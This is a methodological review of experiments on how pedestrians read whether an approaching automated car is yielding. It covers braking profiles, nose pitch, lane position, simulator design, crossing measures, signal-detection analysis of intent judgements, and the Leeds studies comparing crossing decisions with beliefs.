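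People may be better at detecting braking than video experiments suggest. In a third experiment, Ackermann put 23 people beside a test track while a real car with automated speed control approached at 20 or 30 km/h and braked at 0.7, 1.4 or 2.1 m/s². They noticed the braking much sooner than the people watching videos had, almost regardless of the car's speed, how hard it braked or when it began to brake. They reliably detected even the gentlest braking. Ackermann suggests that a real setting offers more sources of information than a screen.

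Based on that evidence, Ackermann recommends smooth, early braking, and the track result is the best support for it. But the car on the track never went faster than 30 km/h, so it remains open whether people there could detect gentle braking from 40 km/h, which they failed to do on screen. The participants also only had to watch for braking, which is easier than deciding whether to walk. Anyone who runs the Leeds pair on a screen should first check that people can see the gentle braking. Otherwise, people may refuse to cross only because the picture is too poor, and their refusal would not show whether they understand why a car slows down.

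### How human drivers brake when they yield

A developer might prefer to copy what drivers do. In *Using distributed simulations to investigate driver-pedestrian interactions and kinematic cues*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2024) connected a driving simulator at Leeds to the walk-in simulator, so that a driver and a pedestrian could respond to each other in real time. Thirty-two pairs met 40 times each. The driver's speed limit was 30 mph (48 km/h), and the pedestrian emerged from behind a bus stop when the car was between 3 and 7 seconds away. Half of the trials took place at a zebra crossing. The researchers told both participants to imagine that they were late for an important meeting.

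At the shorter gaps, drivers usually either barely slowed or braked hard. At 3 seconds, their average deceleration clustered either near zero or around 3.6 m/s². At 4 and 5 seconds, the higher clusters were at about 3.0 and 2.6 m/s². The short distance to the crossing explains much of the hard braking. A car doing 48 km/h is 40 metres away at 3 seconds, and if the driver takes a second to react, stopping at the crossing needs about 3.3 m/s². The drivers who braked hard were doing so about as hard as they had to, and weren't necessarily trying to signal to pedestrians.

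When the pedestrian crossed first, the braking again fell into two groups. In one, the average deceleration was around 2.9 m/s² and the car braked hardest about 22 metres away. In the other, the average was about 0.18 m/s², with the hardest braking about 72 metres away. When the car went first, it had hardly slowed. Yang and colleagues conclude that pedestrians crossed in response to hard, late braking or to soft, early braking, while soft, late braking often ended with the car going first.

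The hard, late pattern is a convincing cue, but the soft, early one is much less so. A deceleration of 0.18 m/s² takes less than 1 km/h off the car's speed each second. A car 72 metres away at 48 km/h is also more than 5 seconds away, a gap that many people accept even when a car doesn't slow down. The likeliest explanation is that most of these pedestrians took the gap and that the driver had little need to brake. Large gaps caused a similar problem in the Leeds trials.

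Yang and colleagues controlled for the gap in their statistical model, and deceleration still strongly predicted who crossed. A zebra crossing by itself no longer did, though it still mattered at short gaps. But in a live encounter, a pedestrian who leans forward or takes a step can also make the driver brake, and the researchers say they did not explore this in depth. A programmed car avoids this problem because it brakes the same way whatever the pedestrian does. The linked simulators are more useful for finding out which kinds of braking are worth programming.

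### The dip of the nose

When a car brakes, its weight shifts forward and its front end sinks. This movement, called pitch, increases with harder braking, so it could help a pedestrian tell that the car is slowing. A developer could exaggerate the pitch with active suspension, or make the car dip before it begins to brake.

In an experiment that Sripada describes, Dietrich and colleagues varied a car's braking and the downward pitch of its nose. They combined steady, hard early and hard late braking with no pitch, normal pitch, exaggerated pitch and pitch that came before the braking. People crossed sooner when the car braked hard early. Pitch had little effect, and participants disliked the artificial versions because they expected the dip to match the braking they saw.

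Tian and colleagues are more positive about pitch, and cite earlier work in which people understood a car sooner when it braked early and pitched strongly. But normal pitch can't help pedestrians much with the early-onset car, because braking at 0.96 m/s² barely tips it; the late-onset car dips more. In a simulator, the researcher has to decide whether the virtual car pitches at all, and leaving pitch out would mainly remove a cue to the harder braking.

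### Position in the lane

An advantage of using lateral position as a signal is that people do not have to judge speed or deceleration. However, it is less obvious which way a yielding car should move. If it moves towards the pedestrian, it could seem to be pulling up for them or threatening them.

*Using the driving behavior of an automated vehicle to communicate* (Fuest, Michalowski and colleagues, 2018) reports a study with 30 pedestrians in which a car driven by a person stood in for an automated one. The pedestrians recognised the car's intention equally quickly whether or not a driver was visible, which suggests that they relied on how the car was driven. According to Sripada and colleagues, drivers in the same research were also asked to show by their driving that they would not stop, and most moved about half a metre away from the pedestrian.

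Sripada and colleagues tested both directions of sideways movement online with 1,104 people. Their animated car drove along a 5-metre-wide lane at about 40 km/h. When it yielded, it began braking 30 metres away and stopped 8.5 metres short. In most trials it also moved 0.4, 0.8 or 1.2 metres sideways, starting from 50 or 30 metres away. Half of the participants saw it move towards them when yielding and away when not, and the other half saw the reverse. Participants held down a key for as long as they felt safe to cross, and after each clip they rated how intuitive the car's behaviour was.

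More people held the key when the yielding car moved towards them than when it kept straight on, and the share rose with the size of the movement. There was no clear pattern when the car moved away from them to yield. Sideways movement made little difference to key presses when the car didn't yield. More than 80% of those who had seen the car move towards them to yield preferred to keep that arrangement, while those who had seen it move away to yield split about evenly.

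The direction of the effect seems sound, but the signal is weak. The best result for a yielding car, from the largest and earliest movement with the turn indicator on, was only 42% of people holding the key during the second that the researchers analysed, when the car had been braking for between about 1.4 and 2.4 seconds. The indicator may account for some of that 42%, because participants took it for a sign of stopping although it did not predict whether the car would yield.

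At the end, only about 34% of participants correctly explained that the movement signalled whether the car would yield, and mentioning a signal in the instructions made no clear difference. Another 10% thought that something was wrong with the car or its driver. In an earlier pilot with 630 people, Sripada and colleagues did not ask for a rating after each clip, and only 7% understood the movement. The later participants probably looked for a meaning because they were asked 56 times whether the car's behaviour was intuitive, a prompt that a pedestrian who meets such a car once would not have.

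Human drivers do something similar on a much smaller scale. Yang and colleagues suggest that drivers carry over a habit from walking, in which a person who gives way passes behind the other. The average position was away from the pedestrian in both cases, by 24 centimetres when the car went first and by 15 when the pedestrian did, although their summary describes drivers as moving away when not yielding and more towards the pedestrian when yielding. Drivers who intend to keep going have an obvious reason to leave more room. The 9-centimetre difference is also only about a twentieth of a car's width, so it is hard to believe that many people saw it from the kerb.

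The larger sideways movements that people responded to would not fit every street. A car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of the 4.2-metre lane at Leeds has 1.2 metres on either side, so the most effective shift in the online study would bring it to the kerb where the pedestrian is standing. A test of braking is simplest if the yielding car and the constant-speed car follow the same line.

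## Setting up the trials and the measures

A session has to include the braking profiles and the constant-speed baseline but be short enough that people still behave like pedestrians at the end. The experiment in *At the Zebra Crossing* (Giles, Markkula and colleagues, 2019) is simple enough to serve as a worked example. Twenty people aged 24 to 60 put on a virtual-reality headset and stood at a zebra crossing on a two-lane road 5.85 metres wide. Each faced 16 approaching cars, one per trial, and pressed a button when they thought it was safe to cross. Their viewpoint then moved across the road at 1.31 metres a second.

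### Choosing the approaches

The starting gaps should lie on both sides of the critical gap. Giles and colleagues used 2.29, 4.58 and 6.87 seconds. On the worked curve from the baseline trials, people would accept those gaps about 4%, 38% and 90% of the time if the car held its speed. The viewpoint needed about 2.2 seconds to clear the near lane, so at the shortest gap even someone who pressed the button at once would barely have cleared it in time.

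The next step is to combine each gap with at least two speeds, here 25 and 50 km/h, and to match every yielding trial with a constant-speed trial. In six of the 16 trials, the car kept a constant speed, with one trial for each combination of gap and speed. In eight others, the car started from the same places and braked steadily to a stop. The table lists those eight, with the deceleration and stopping time calculated from the distances and speeds.

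| Starting gap | Speed | Starting distance | Stops short by | Braking | Time until it stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.29 s | 25 km/h | 15.9 m | 4 m | 2.03 m/s² | 3.4 s |
| 2.29 s | 50 km/h | 31.8 m | 4 m | 3.47 m/s² | 4.0 s |
| 2.29 s | 50 km/h | 31.8 m | 8 m | 4.05 m/s² | 3.4 s |
| 4.58 s | 25 km/h | 31.8 m | 4 m | 0.87 m/s² | 8.0 s |
| 4.58 s | 50 km/h | 63.6 m | 4 m | 1.62 m/s² | 8.6 s |
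| 4.58 s | 50 km/h | 63.6 m | 8 m | 1.73 m/s² | 8.0 s |
| 6.87 s | 25 km/h | 47.7 m | 4 m | 0.55 m/s² | 12.6 s |
| 6.87 s | 50 km/h | 95.4 m | 4 m | 1.06 m/s² | 13.2 s |

The 8-metre stops allow one clean comparison. A car that starts at 50 km/h and stops 8 metres short has, at every moment, twice the distance and twice the speed of a car that starts at 25 km/h with the same gap and stops 4 metres short. The two therefore have the same time to arrival and tau-dot throughout, and they stop at the same time. If people respond to them differently, the reason must be speed, distance or something that depends on either, such as looming.

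Comparing the 4-metre and 8-metre stops at 50 km/h is harder to interpret, because the car that stops further back also brakes harder and comes to rest about 0.6 seconds sooner. To move the stopping place back by 4 metres without changing how hard the car brakes, the researcher has to start the braking 4 metres earlier, so the car must first travel some way at constant speed. Giles and colleagues' cars braked from the moment they appeared, so their design cannot show the effect of when braking begins. Testing that requires pairs like the early-onset and late-onset cars at Leeds, which start and stop in the same places. It is best to vary onset and stopping distance in separate sets of trials.

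In the last two trials the car slowed from 50 to 5 km/h and then rolled on past the crossing. Such trials are useful because they can identify people who take any braking as permission to go. But when this car reached 5 km/h it was still 8 metres, or 5.8 seconds, away, which left enough time to cross both lanes, so a person could sensibly go in front of it without expecting it to stop. A better test would use a car that eases off the brake when the remaining gap is too short to cross in.

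### Hiding the car, ordering the trials and keeping them few

If people can watch the car before the trial begins, they may decide whether to cross before timing starts. In the headset, participants looked straight across the road until they felt ready, then turned their heads to the right. Turning made the car appear, already moving, but participants had not been told that it would. Tian and colleagues covered the road on the participant's right with a white rectangle and removed it as the participant's head turned.

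The drawback is that a car appears suddenly at full speed, perhaps only 2.29 seconds away. Some people will refuse that gap because they have not yet worked out what they are looking at. The matched constant-speed car appears just as suddenly, so the two can still be compared, but the share of people who cross at the shortest gaps is probably lower than it would be on a street where they see traffic coming.

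The order of the approaches should be random and different for each person, as it was at Leeds. This spreads the effects of learning and tiredness across all of them, although it doesn't stop people from learning.

Giles and colleagues showed each person each approach only once, to keep their crossing behaviour natural. Somebody who has faced the same car fifty times may recognise it from its starting position and respond from memory. But single showings make the results less precise. With 20 answers for each approach, a share near one half has a margin of error of about 22 percentage points either way. When Wang and colleagues reanalysed 14 of the 16 trials, people accepted both of the longer gaps more often when the constant-speed car was faster, but neither difference was statistically significant. Adding participants would be better than adding repetitions, because it narrows the margin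 without giving anyone extra practice. Measuring how consistent each person is, however, requires at least two showings of each approach, which the Leeds participants had.

### Ways of responding

Walking is the most natural response, and people can do it safely in a projection room, where images of the street surround a floor they can walk on. The researcher then has to define when a crossing begins. At Leeds, it began when the person was past the edge of the pavement and moving forward at more than about 0.36 metres a second, provided they were at least 1.1 metres past the edge two seconds later. The last condition excludes people who lean out, or who start to cross and change their minds. The measured start also depends on which part of the body the equipment tracks. Schneider, Maruhn and colleagues (2021), in *Pedestrian Crossing Decisions in Virtual Environments*, found that timing by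 the head put the start of a crossing about a tenth of a second later than timing by the hip and feet.

Schneider and colleagues gave the same task to 90 young adults, 30 on a test track, 30 in a projection room and 30 in headsets. Two cars approached at 30 or 50 km/h with a gap of 1 to 5 seconds between them, and people stepped forward if they thought they could cross in the gap. They accepted 47.5% of gaps on the track, 45% in the projection room and 36% in the headset. On the track, most people who accepted a gap stepped forward before the first car had fully passed, while people in the simulators tended to start later. In the projection room, 11.5% of the crossings would have ended in a collision at the person's usual walking speed, compared with 3.8% on the track and 2.8% in the headset.

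They also report that speed affected acceptance in both simulators but not on the track. This is weaker evidence that simulators distort behavior than it seems, because the estimated effect on the track had the same sign and was about two-thirds as large, and the ranges of uncertainty overlap widely. The track was also near Munich and the simulators were in Versailles, so the groups may have differed in more than the equipment. And since the cars never braked, the experiment can't show whether people read braking differently in a simulator. These results are a good reason not to assume that a percentage measured in a headset applies on a street. Comparisons between two approaches in the same headset are safer.

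Pressing a button gives an exact time and removes differences in walking speed, which is why Wang and colleagues chose the headset data for their model. But a person who has pressed the button can't hurry or step back, and knows that nothing will hit them. Kooijman, Happee and de Winter (2019), in *How Do eHMIs Affect Pedestrians' Crossing Behavior?*, observe that much earlier research asked people to imagine crossing without giving them a way to do it. They put 24 people in a headset and a motion-tracking suit instead.

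A less expensive compromise is to have participants physically take only the first step of the crossing. In *Efficient Paradigm to Measure Street-Crossing Onset Time of Pedestrians in Video-Based Interactions* (2020), 34 people stood in front of two large television screens on a mat that represented the sidewalk, and stepped off it when they felt safe to cross. Pressure sensors under the mat recorded when they stepped off. Participants reported that the step felt natural.

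Some researchers have people move a slider between "not at all willing to cross" and "totally willing to cross" as the car approaches. *Efficient Paradigm* points out that crossing is all or nothing, so a slider can't measure how long a pedestrian holds up traffic. A slider may still be worth using in a pilot, because the trace shows when in the approach a person's confidence starts to rise. The main distortion is that people can freely move the slider back, so they may raise it long before they would step into the road.

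Asking participants to judge a scene after watching it is the easiest method to run, but it loses the most information. In *Gap Acceptance Study of Pedestrians Crossing Between Platooning Autonomous Vehicles*, Woodman, Lu and colleagues (2019) showed 28 people 32 scenes through a headset. The scenes showed four driverless pods passing in a line, at four speeds between 1 and 16 km/h and with gaps of 2 to 5 seconds. After each scene, participants were asked, "Would you cross between the pods?" The pods never changed speed, so an answer given afterwards could still describe the gap. The method fails with a yielding car because the viewer has already seen the car stop before answering. The researcher would have to cut the scene while the car was still moving.

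### What to measure

The share of people who cross is the simplest measure and the right one for constant-speed trials. It is nearly useless when the car yields, because almost everybody crosses in the end, so the researcher needs to record when they cross.

Crossing initiation time is the time from the start of the trial to the first step or button press. It is misleading when the approaches differ in length. In Giles and colleagues' design, a person who always sets off one second after the car stops would have an initiation time of 4.4 seconds in the shortest yielding trial and 14.2 seconds in the longest, despite behaving the same way in both. Tian and colleagues rejected the measure for this reason, since even their gently braking cars with the same 6-second starting gap took between 11.3 and 11.7 seconds to stop, depending on speed.

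This problem affects a result from Wang and colleagues, who found that at the 2.29-second gap, people crossed earlier in front of the yielding car that started at 25 km/h than in front of the one that started at 50 km/h. They took this as a sign that people interpret low speed as yielding. They may be right, but if both cars stopped 4 metres short, the slower one also stopped more than half a second sooner. The matched pair, with the faster car stopping at 8 metres, would be a fairer test. They also found that people crossed earlier when the faster car stopped at 8 metres instead of 4, but the car stopped sooner in that case too.

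Average initiation times can hide when people started crossing, even when the approaches last equally long. Giles and colleagues found that crossings in front of yielding cars often fell into two clusters, one soon after the car appeared and one when it had nearly or completely stopped. The average can fall between them, at a moment when hardly anyone set off. In Wang and colleagues' analysis of the 4.58-second gap, more people crossed early and fewer crossed later when the car was faster, and the two differences cancelled out in the average. Plotting the share of people who have crossed by each moment avoids this problem.

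Tian and colleagues measured the distance to the car at the pedestrian's first step. Within a single braking profile, this distance shows exactly when the person stepped out, as long as the car is still moving. It is less informative for comparing profiles. At 12.4 metres, the late-onset Leeds car braking from 40 km/h is going about 50% faster than the early-onset one, so two people who step out at that distance face different risks. Once the car has stopped, the distance is the same whether a person leaves at once or hesitates for three seconds.

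The safety margin is the time to arrival at the first step minus the time the person needs to get clear. It suits constant-speed trials, but when the car is braking, the time to arrival is too small and so the margin is too. When that early-onset car is 12.4 metres away, the time to arrival is 2.8 seconds and a 4.2-metre lane takes about 3 seconds to cross, so the margin is −0.2 seconds even though the car will stop. Once the car is at rest, the margin is infinite. Tian and colleagues reanalysed their late crossings without margins above 12 seconds, but this excludes many of the people who waited longest.

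They also found that early crossers had margins about 0.9 seconds larger in front of the gently braking car than in front of the others, though they had stepped out at similar distances. The braking created the extra margin, but a researcher who reported only safety margins could easily mistake it for greater caution by the pedestrians.

A negative margin can still be useful in this test. A person who steps out with too little time to cross at the car's present speed is either reckless or expects the car to slow further. If the same people never do this when the car holds its speed, recklessness probably doesn't explain it.

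### Separating the crossings by what the car was doing

Each yielding trial has three periods: before the car's braking becomes visible, from then until the car stops, and after it stops. Pedestrians who cross in the first period are responding to the gap, and those who cross in the third are responding to a stationary car, so only those who cross in the second have acted on the motion of a car that could still hit them.

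The second moment is easy to find, but the first has to be chosen. Tian and colleagues set it by distance. For the early-onset car from 40 km/h, the boundary was 28.7 metres, which the car reached only after 4.2 seconds of braking. Some people who crossed before that point may well have noticed the braking. A boundary this late makes the middle group too small, which is safer than making it too large but could hide a real advantage of gentle braking. Researchers could instead run a short detection task on the same equipment and set the boundary where, say, half of the viewers report that the car is slowing.

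People also need time to turn a decision into a movement. Wang and colleagues gave their simulated pedestrian a delay that averaged 0.6 seconds. If real people are similar, someone who sets off 0.3 seconds after braking becomes visible probably decided before seeing it, and someone who sets off 0.3 seconds after the car stops probably decided while it was still rolling. It is therefore sensible to check whether the result changes when both boundaries are moved 0.6 seconds later.

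Crossings that begin in the last half second before the vehicle stops need a separate count, because the pedestrian might only have seen a large gap open up.

The middle period also differs in length between profiles. With the Leeds boundaries, it lasts 7.4 seconds for the early-onset car from 40 km/h and 4.7 seconds for the late-onset one. If, for illustration, 5% of those still waiting lost patience each second and stepped out without looking at the braking, about 32% would go during the longer period and 22% during the shorter. A comparison of two braking profiles should therefore use the rate at which waiting people set off, as well as the total. The matched constant-speed trial partly guards against mistaking impatience for a response to braking, because people who were merely impatient would step out in front of that car too. At Leeds, nobody crossed late in front of a constant-speed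 car.

### Asking directly about intent

A direct question about the car's intent is the obvious supplement to gap acceptance. In a second task, after all the crossing trials and a 10-minute break, Tian and colleagues cut each approach short and asked participants whether the car was stopping for them or maintaining its speed and passing. That order is sensible because a person who has just answered dozens of questions about stopping will look for signs of it when crossing.

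Answering "stopping" is a hit when the car is yielding and a false alarm when it is holding its speed. A high hit rate alone is little evidence that people can tell the two apart, since a person who always answered "stopping" would score 100%.

In an invented example, people watch 100 yielding clips and 100 constant-speed clips at each of two speeds. For the slow car, they say "stopping" in 90 of the yielding clips and 60 of the constant-speed ones. For the fast car, they say it in 70 and 20. The difference between hits and false alarms is 30 points for the slow car and 50 for the fast one, so people are better at telling whether the fast car is yielding. Comparing hits alone would wrongly suggest that they understand the slow car better.

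Psychologists usually express this as

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z turns a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A d′ of zero means that people can't tell the two kinds of car apart. In the example, d′ is 1.28 − 0.25 = 1.03 for the slow car and 0.52 − (−0.84) = 1.36 for the fast one. The slow car's high hit rate comes from people's readiness to say "stopping", and the Leeds participants did lean towards that answer when cars were slow.

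### How the design goes wrong

If every car yields, people learn that they can cross whenever they like, and over the session they start crossing earlier, even at gaps they refused at the start. *Efficient Paradigm* included cars that did not yield to prevent this, but all of them had a visible driver, so every driverless car stopped. This was deliberate, on the grounds that automated vehicles would always yield at such a crossing. The same design would undermine a test of whether people can read a car's motion, because participants could learn that an empty driver's seat means the car will stop. They would then cross early and confidently in front of driverless cars, regardless of how the cars braked. The remedy is to have the same driverless car hold its speed in a good share of the trials, from every starting position that the yielding car uses.

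The mistake of using only one speed is harder to spot. Distance is then always the same multiple of the starting time gap, so a curve drawn against either one fits equally well. People who treat any slow car as a yielding one would also go unnoticed. Researchers can find the mistake only by adding a second speed.

Scripted cars follow their programmed path whatever the pedestrian does, as Wang and colleagues point out about the headset experiment. This makes the trials comparable, but it removes a test people can use on a street, which is to edge forward and see whether the driver responds. In a walking experiment, the problem shows up as half-steps and retreats that become rarer during the session as people find that they have no effect, but if participants responded with a button, there would be no sign of it. Simulators in which the car reacts solve this problem, but the car's approach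 then differs for every participant.

People can also learn from the feedback. In *Efficient Paradigm*, people who stepped out in front of a car that was not yielding saw a red screen reading "not safe to cross!" and repeated the trial. This teaches them caution and what a non-yielding car looks like. To check for learning, researchers can compare the first and second showings of each approach. If each approach appeared only once, they can test whether trial order predicts when people crossed. If the middle group of crossings grows steadily through the session, people may be learning the experiment's particular cars, and the first few trials are the better guide to what they would understand on the street.

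## Comparing crossing decisions with judgements of the car's intent

If people act on their reading of a car's intent, they should start crossing soonest on the approaches they most often judge to be yielding. Checking this requires crossing data and judgements from the same people for the same approaches. Tian and colleagues collected both at Leeds, and they knew of no earlier study that had done so.

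### Two tasks with the same approaches

The car started 3 or 6 seconds away at 25, 40 or 55 km/h, and it braked early, braked late or held its speed, which made 18 approaches. In the first task, each of the 30 participants faced every approach twice and either crossed or stayed where they were, giving 1,080 trials. The car yielded in two thirds of the trials.

In the second task, participants judged whether the car was stopping or passing. Tian and colleagues made four clips of each approach, each ending with the car at a different distance. When the car was braking, the earliest-ending clip showed little or no sign of it, and the last showed the car coming to rest. Each participant judged all 72 clips once, which gives 2,160 answers. The clips lasted from one second to almost 12.

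### Early crossings

From a 3-second start, almost nobody crossed early, whatever the car did, and almost nobody crossed at all if it held its speed. The table therefore covers only the 6-second start and gives the number of early crossings in 60 trials.

| Starting speed | Braked early | Braked late | Held its speed | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 km/h | 31 | 31 | 32 | 94 of 180 (52%) |
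| 40 km/h | 43 | 33 | 36 | 112 of 180 (62%) |
| 55 km/h | 44 | 44 | 37 | 125 of 180 (69%) |

The car's behaviour made no significant difference. Until the boundary between early and late crossings, the late-braking car moved almost the same way as the constant-speed car, so the difference between their early-crossing counts shows how much the counts can vary by chance. At 55 km/h, the late-braking car had been braking for less than 0.2 seconds by that boundary, but people crossed early in front of it seven more times than in front of the constant-speed car. The early-braking car also had seven more early crossings than the constant-speed car at both 40 and 55 km/h.

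Across the three speeds, people crossed early in 66% of trials with early braking and 58% with none. The margin of error on that difference is roughly 10 percentage points, so the experiment can't rule out a modest effect.

Most of these people probably decided before they could see much braking. Early crossers were 1.22 metres further from the car for each extra km/h of starting speed, about what we would expect if they stepped out 1.6 seconds after it appeared, regardless of its speed. In that time, the early-braking car that starts at 40 km/h slows by only 5.5 km/h.

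Accepting a long gap is therefore no evidence that a person has read the car's intent, and no evidence that they haven't.

### Late crossings

When the car braked, everyone who did not cross early crossed later. Nearly three quarters of these late crossings came from the 3-second start, where hardly anyone crossed early.

When the car braked late, people tended to wait until it had stopped completely. When it braked early, more of them set off before it stopped, and on average they were 0.78 metres further from the car as they did so. The difference in timing is probably larger than this distance suggests, because people setting off at the same moment before each stop would have been further from the late-braking car. One second before stopping, the late-braking car, slowing at 2.34 m/s², has 1.17 metres left to roll, while the early-braking car, slowing at 0.96 m/s², has 0.48 metres.

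A higher starting speed encouraged early crossings but seemed to discourage late ones. Late crossers set off closer to cars that had started faster, by about 2 centimetres for each extra km/h, or 60 centimetres between 25 and 55 km/h. Some of this may be a selection effect. In the 6-second approaches, more people had already crossed in front of the faster cars, so those still waiting were probably more cautious. Analysing the 3-second approaches alone would be a useful check, because they largely avoid this problem.

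Safety margins for late crossings also fell with speed, by about 2 seconds over the same range, but this adds little evidence because they would have fallen by about that much even if speed had no effect on when people moved. For example, if a person set off one second before an early-braking car from the 6-second start stopped, the time to arrival at that moment would be 4.5 seconds if the car started at 25 km/h and 2.4 seconds if it started at 55 km/h.

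### Slow cars that seem to be stopping

After the first clip of a car holding 25 km/h from a 6-second start, nearly 90% of participants wrongly thought that it was giving way. From a 3-second start, 65% did.

The late-braking cars provide a second check, because at 25 km/h their first clips ended just before braking began. Participants had again seen only a car at a steady speed, and about 94% (from 6 seconds) and 60% (from 3 seconds) said it was stopping. In the clip from 6 seconds, they had watched the car for more than three seconds, and it was less than 20 metres away.

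People corrected themselves as they saw more. When the car kept a constant speed, each longer clip cut the odds of a "stopping" answer by about 70%. Increasing the speed from 25 to 55 km/h had a larger effect, cutting those odds to about a twentieth. For cars that braked early, the same increase cut the odds to a little over a fifth, so people were more likely to miss real yielding when the car was fast.

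People have some reason to expect a slow car to stop. When both cars start 6 seconds away, a car at 25 km/h needs less than half the braking of a car at 55 km/h to stop short of the pedestrian. Most cars in the first task had yielded, which may also have encouraged "stopping" answers. But they yielded equally often at every speed, so this can't explain why people made the mistake mainly with slow cars.

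Participants had to choose between two answers, so some of the 90% may have been guessing. Tzigieras (2025), in *Cognitive Mechanisms of Behaviour Estimation*, combined each of the same judgements with the confidence rating that followed it. This gave a belief that the car was stopping, from 0 to 100%, with the least confident answers counting as 50%. The belief was still stronger when the car was slower or had started with a longer time gap, so guessing alone does not explain the pattern.

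Participants also recognised yielding better when the car braked early, even in clips that ended at a similar tau-dot. Tian and colleagues attribute this to participants having more time to gather evidence. That is plausible, but a car that brakes early is also slower at the same distance, so the better recognition may partly reflect the same tendency to assume that any slow car is yielding. Testing participants with clips of a car holding those lower speeds would show how much this tendency contributes.

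Wang and colleagues (2026) include this reading of low speed among the crossing phenomena that a realistic pedestrian model should reproduce. The Leeds judgements are good evidence that people read low speed this way, but they don't settle whether that belief makes people cross.

### Where belief and crossing part ways

Higher speed made people more likely to cross early and less likely to think that the car was stopping. If people had crossed early because they expected the car to yield, early crossing should have been most common at the lowest speed, but it was least common there. Tian and colleagues conclude that when the gap is large, what people expect the car to do may not directly affect whether they cross.

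Belief and crossing also differed with the 3-second start, where 65% of participants thought that the car holding 25 km/h was giving way, but hardly anyone walked out in front of it. Misjudging the car's intent carried no risk in the judging task, but crossing on a wrong judgement would put the person in front of a moving car. Participants also had too little time to cross the lane, because the car was 2 seconds away when the first clip ended.

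Believing that the car was stopping may still have had some influence on early crossings. In the constant-speed experiments on looming, halving the looming roughly quadrupled the odds of crossing. At the same time gap, a car doing 55 km/h looms less than half as much as one doing 25 km/h, so the odds of crossing in front of the faster car should be almost five times as high. In the table of early crossings, they are only about twice as high. Perhaps some people crossed in front of the slow car because they thought it was stopping, which would narrow the difference. This is weak evidence, because the looming experiments had different participants and used streams of traffic instead of a single car.

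### Two stages, or a response to danger alone

Tian and colleagues propose that pedestrians decide in two stages. While the car is far away, they go mainly by the size of the gap and ignore whether the car is yielding. If they haven't crossed by the time it is closer, they consider its speed and how it is driving.

The cues conflict between the two stages, because the shrinking gap is a reason to wait while the falling speed is a reason to go. The researchers suggest that people avoid deciding in this "dilemma zone". They cross either at once or when the car has nearly stopped, so the crossings form two clusters.

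This account fits the opposite effects of speed, but the two clusters support it less strongly. A person whose only rule is to go whenever the time to arrival is long enough would also tend to cross either at the start or near the end, because the time to arrival is shorter in between.

Late crossers may instead be responding only to how dangerous the car looks at each moment, without inferring what it will do. This explanation fits the late crossings surprisingly well.

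All the yielding cars stopped the same distance short, so at any given distance, a car that braked more gently was slower, had a longer time to arrival and loomed less. Braking was gentler when it began early, when the car's initial speed was lower and when the initial gap was longer. Late crossers set off further from the car in these same three conditions.

The rival explanation therefore predicts the direction of all three effects without assuming that pedestrians read the car's intent. But gentler braking from the same starting point also lasts longer, which gives people more time to work out that the car is yielding. Both explanations therefore predict much the same pattern of late crossings.

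The simplest version of the rival explanation, that people judge danger only by time to arrival, does not easily explain why someone would refuse a 6-second gap and then accept a shorter one. It would have to include another factor, such as the car's speed, because a car at walking pace is easier to dodge and would do less harm.

Wang and colleagues' 2024 simulated pedestrian gives the rival explanation some support, even though it does not explicitly represent the car's intent. When a yielding car started 2.29 seconds away, the simulated pedestrian crossed earlier if the car's initial speed was lower, and when the car started 6.87 seconds away, it crossed earlier if the initial speed was higher, as people did. It also crossed earlier when the car stopped further away.

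But the simulated pedestrian learned by trial and error when it was safe to cross. The simulation's constant-speed cars never went slower than 25 km/h, so any car below that speed was going to stop. The simulated pedestrian could have learned to exploit this without a separate belief about yielding. The simulation shows that the pattern can arise without an explicit belief, but not that people ignore what the car will do next.

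Tian and colleagues take the agreement between the two tasks as evidence that people actively estimate the car's behaviour when deciding whether to cross. Early braking led to better judgements and more crossings before the car stopped, and low speed was associated with "stopping" answers and earlier late crossings. But this agreement is between conditions, so the two responses could be unrelated. People could answer "stopping" because they read intent from a slow, gently braking car, and cross because the car looks harmless. Tzigieras, who later modelled how these beliefs form, also assumes that they influence the decision to cross.

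### Experiments that could separate the explanations

One method is to show people two cars that pose the same danger at a given moment but got there differently. The Leeds approaches already include such a pair of early-braking cars, both of which brake at about 1.3 m/s². One starts 6 seconds away at 55 km/h and has slowed to 25 km/h when it is 20.75 metres from the pedestrian. The other first appears at that distance, 3 seconds away at 25 km/h. Their last 5.3 seconds are practically identical, but a pedestrian has already watched the first car slow down for 6.4 seconds.

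If pedestrians respond only to the danger at each moment, the same person should set off at the same point in both approaches. If they set off sooner in front of the car that has been braking for longer, that would be evidence against this explanation, although they might only have needed time to see that the car was slowing. The clips used for judging intent allow a similar comparison, because two of them end with these cars about 6 metres away, after 9.3 and 2.9 seconds of watching.

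There are too few existing crossings to settle the matter. In front of the 55 km/h car, people crossed early in 44 of the 60 trials. The remaining 16 trials probably came from the more cautious participants. A new experiment could send another car past first, so that nobody could cross until the early period was over.

A harder problem is that people can predict where a car will stop without attributing any intent to it, as they can with a rolling ball. A car that brakes too weakly at first and harder later would help to distinguish predicting motion from reading intent. During the weak braking, a pedestrian who only projects the car's present motion would expect it not to stop in time and should wait, while one who thinks the car has decided to yield might step out, trusting it to brake harder. Tzigieras's second experiment included the opposite case, a car that slows early and then rolls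 on without stopping.

Researchers could also change what people expect while keeping the motion the same. Suppose that blue cars yield in most trials and white cars rarely do, but that in some trials both move in exactly the same way. In those trials, a person who responds only to visible danger would treat the two colours alike. If people step out sooner in front of the blue car while it is still moving, their belief about what it will do must be affecting the decision. That belief would come from the colour, however, so the experiment would have to be combined with one that varies the braking to test whether people read intent from motion.

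### Limits of the Leeds comparison

The street had one lane and one approaching car, so participants didn't have to watch a second direction or choose between this gap and the next one. All of them had recently lived in the United Kingdom, and people used to drivers who seldom give way might not think a car at 25 km/h is about to stop. There was no engine or tyre noise. Tzigieras notes that the researchers deliberately did not tell participants that the car was automated, although they could see that it had no driver.

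The most serious limit on what the study can show about intent is that participants crossed and judged in separate tasks. When they judged the clips, they had already faced each approach twice, and they were standing still with nothing at stake. Tian and colleagues acknowledge that spoken judgements may introduce their own biases. Being asked about the car may also have prompted participants to form a belief about it that they had not needed when deciding whether to cross.

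## Using computer models in place of pedestrians

The trials need a simulator, dozens of volunteers and many repetitions, and their results cover only a handful of approaches. A developer has far more to choose from. Combining five starting speeds, five starting gaps, five moments to begin braking and four stopping distances gives 500 approaches. Showing each one twice to 30 people would take 30,000 trials, compared with 1,080 in the Leeds crossing task. A developer could instead test all 500 with a computer model that predicts when a person would step out, then try only the best few with people.

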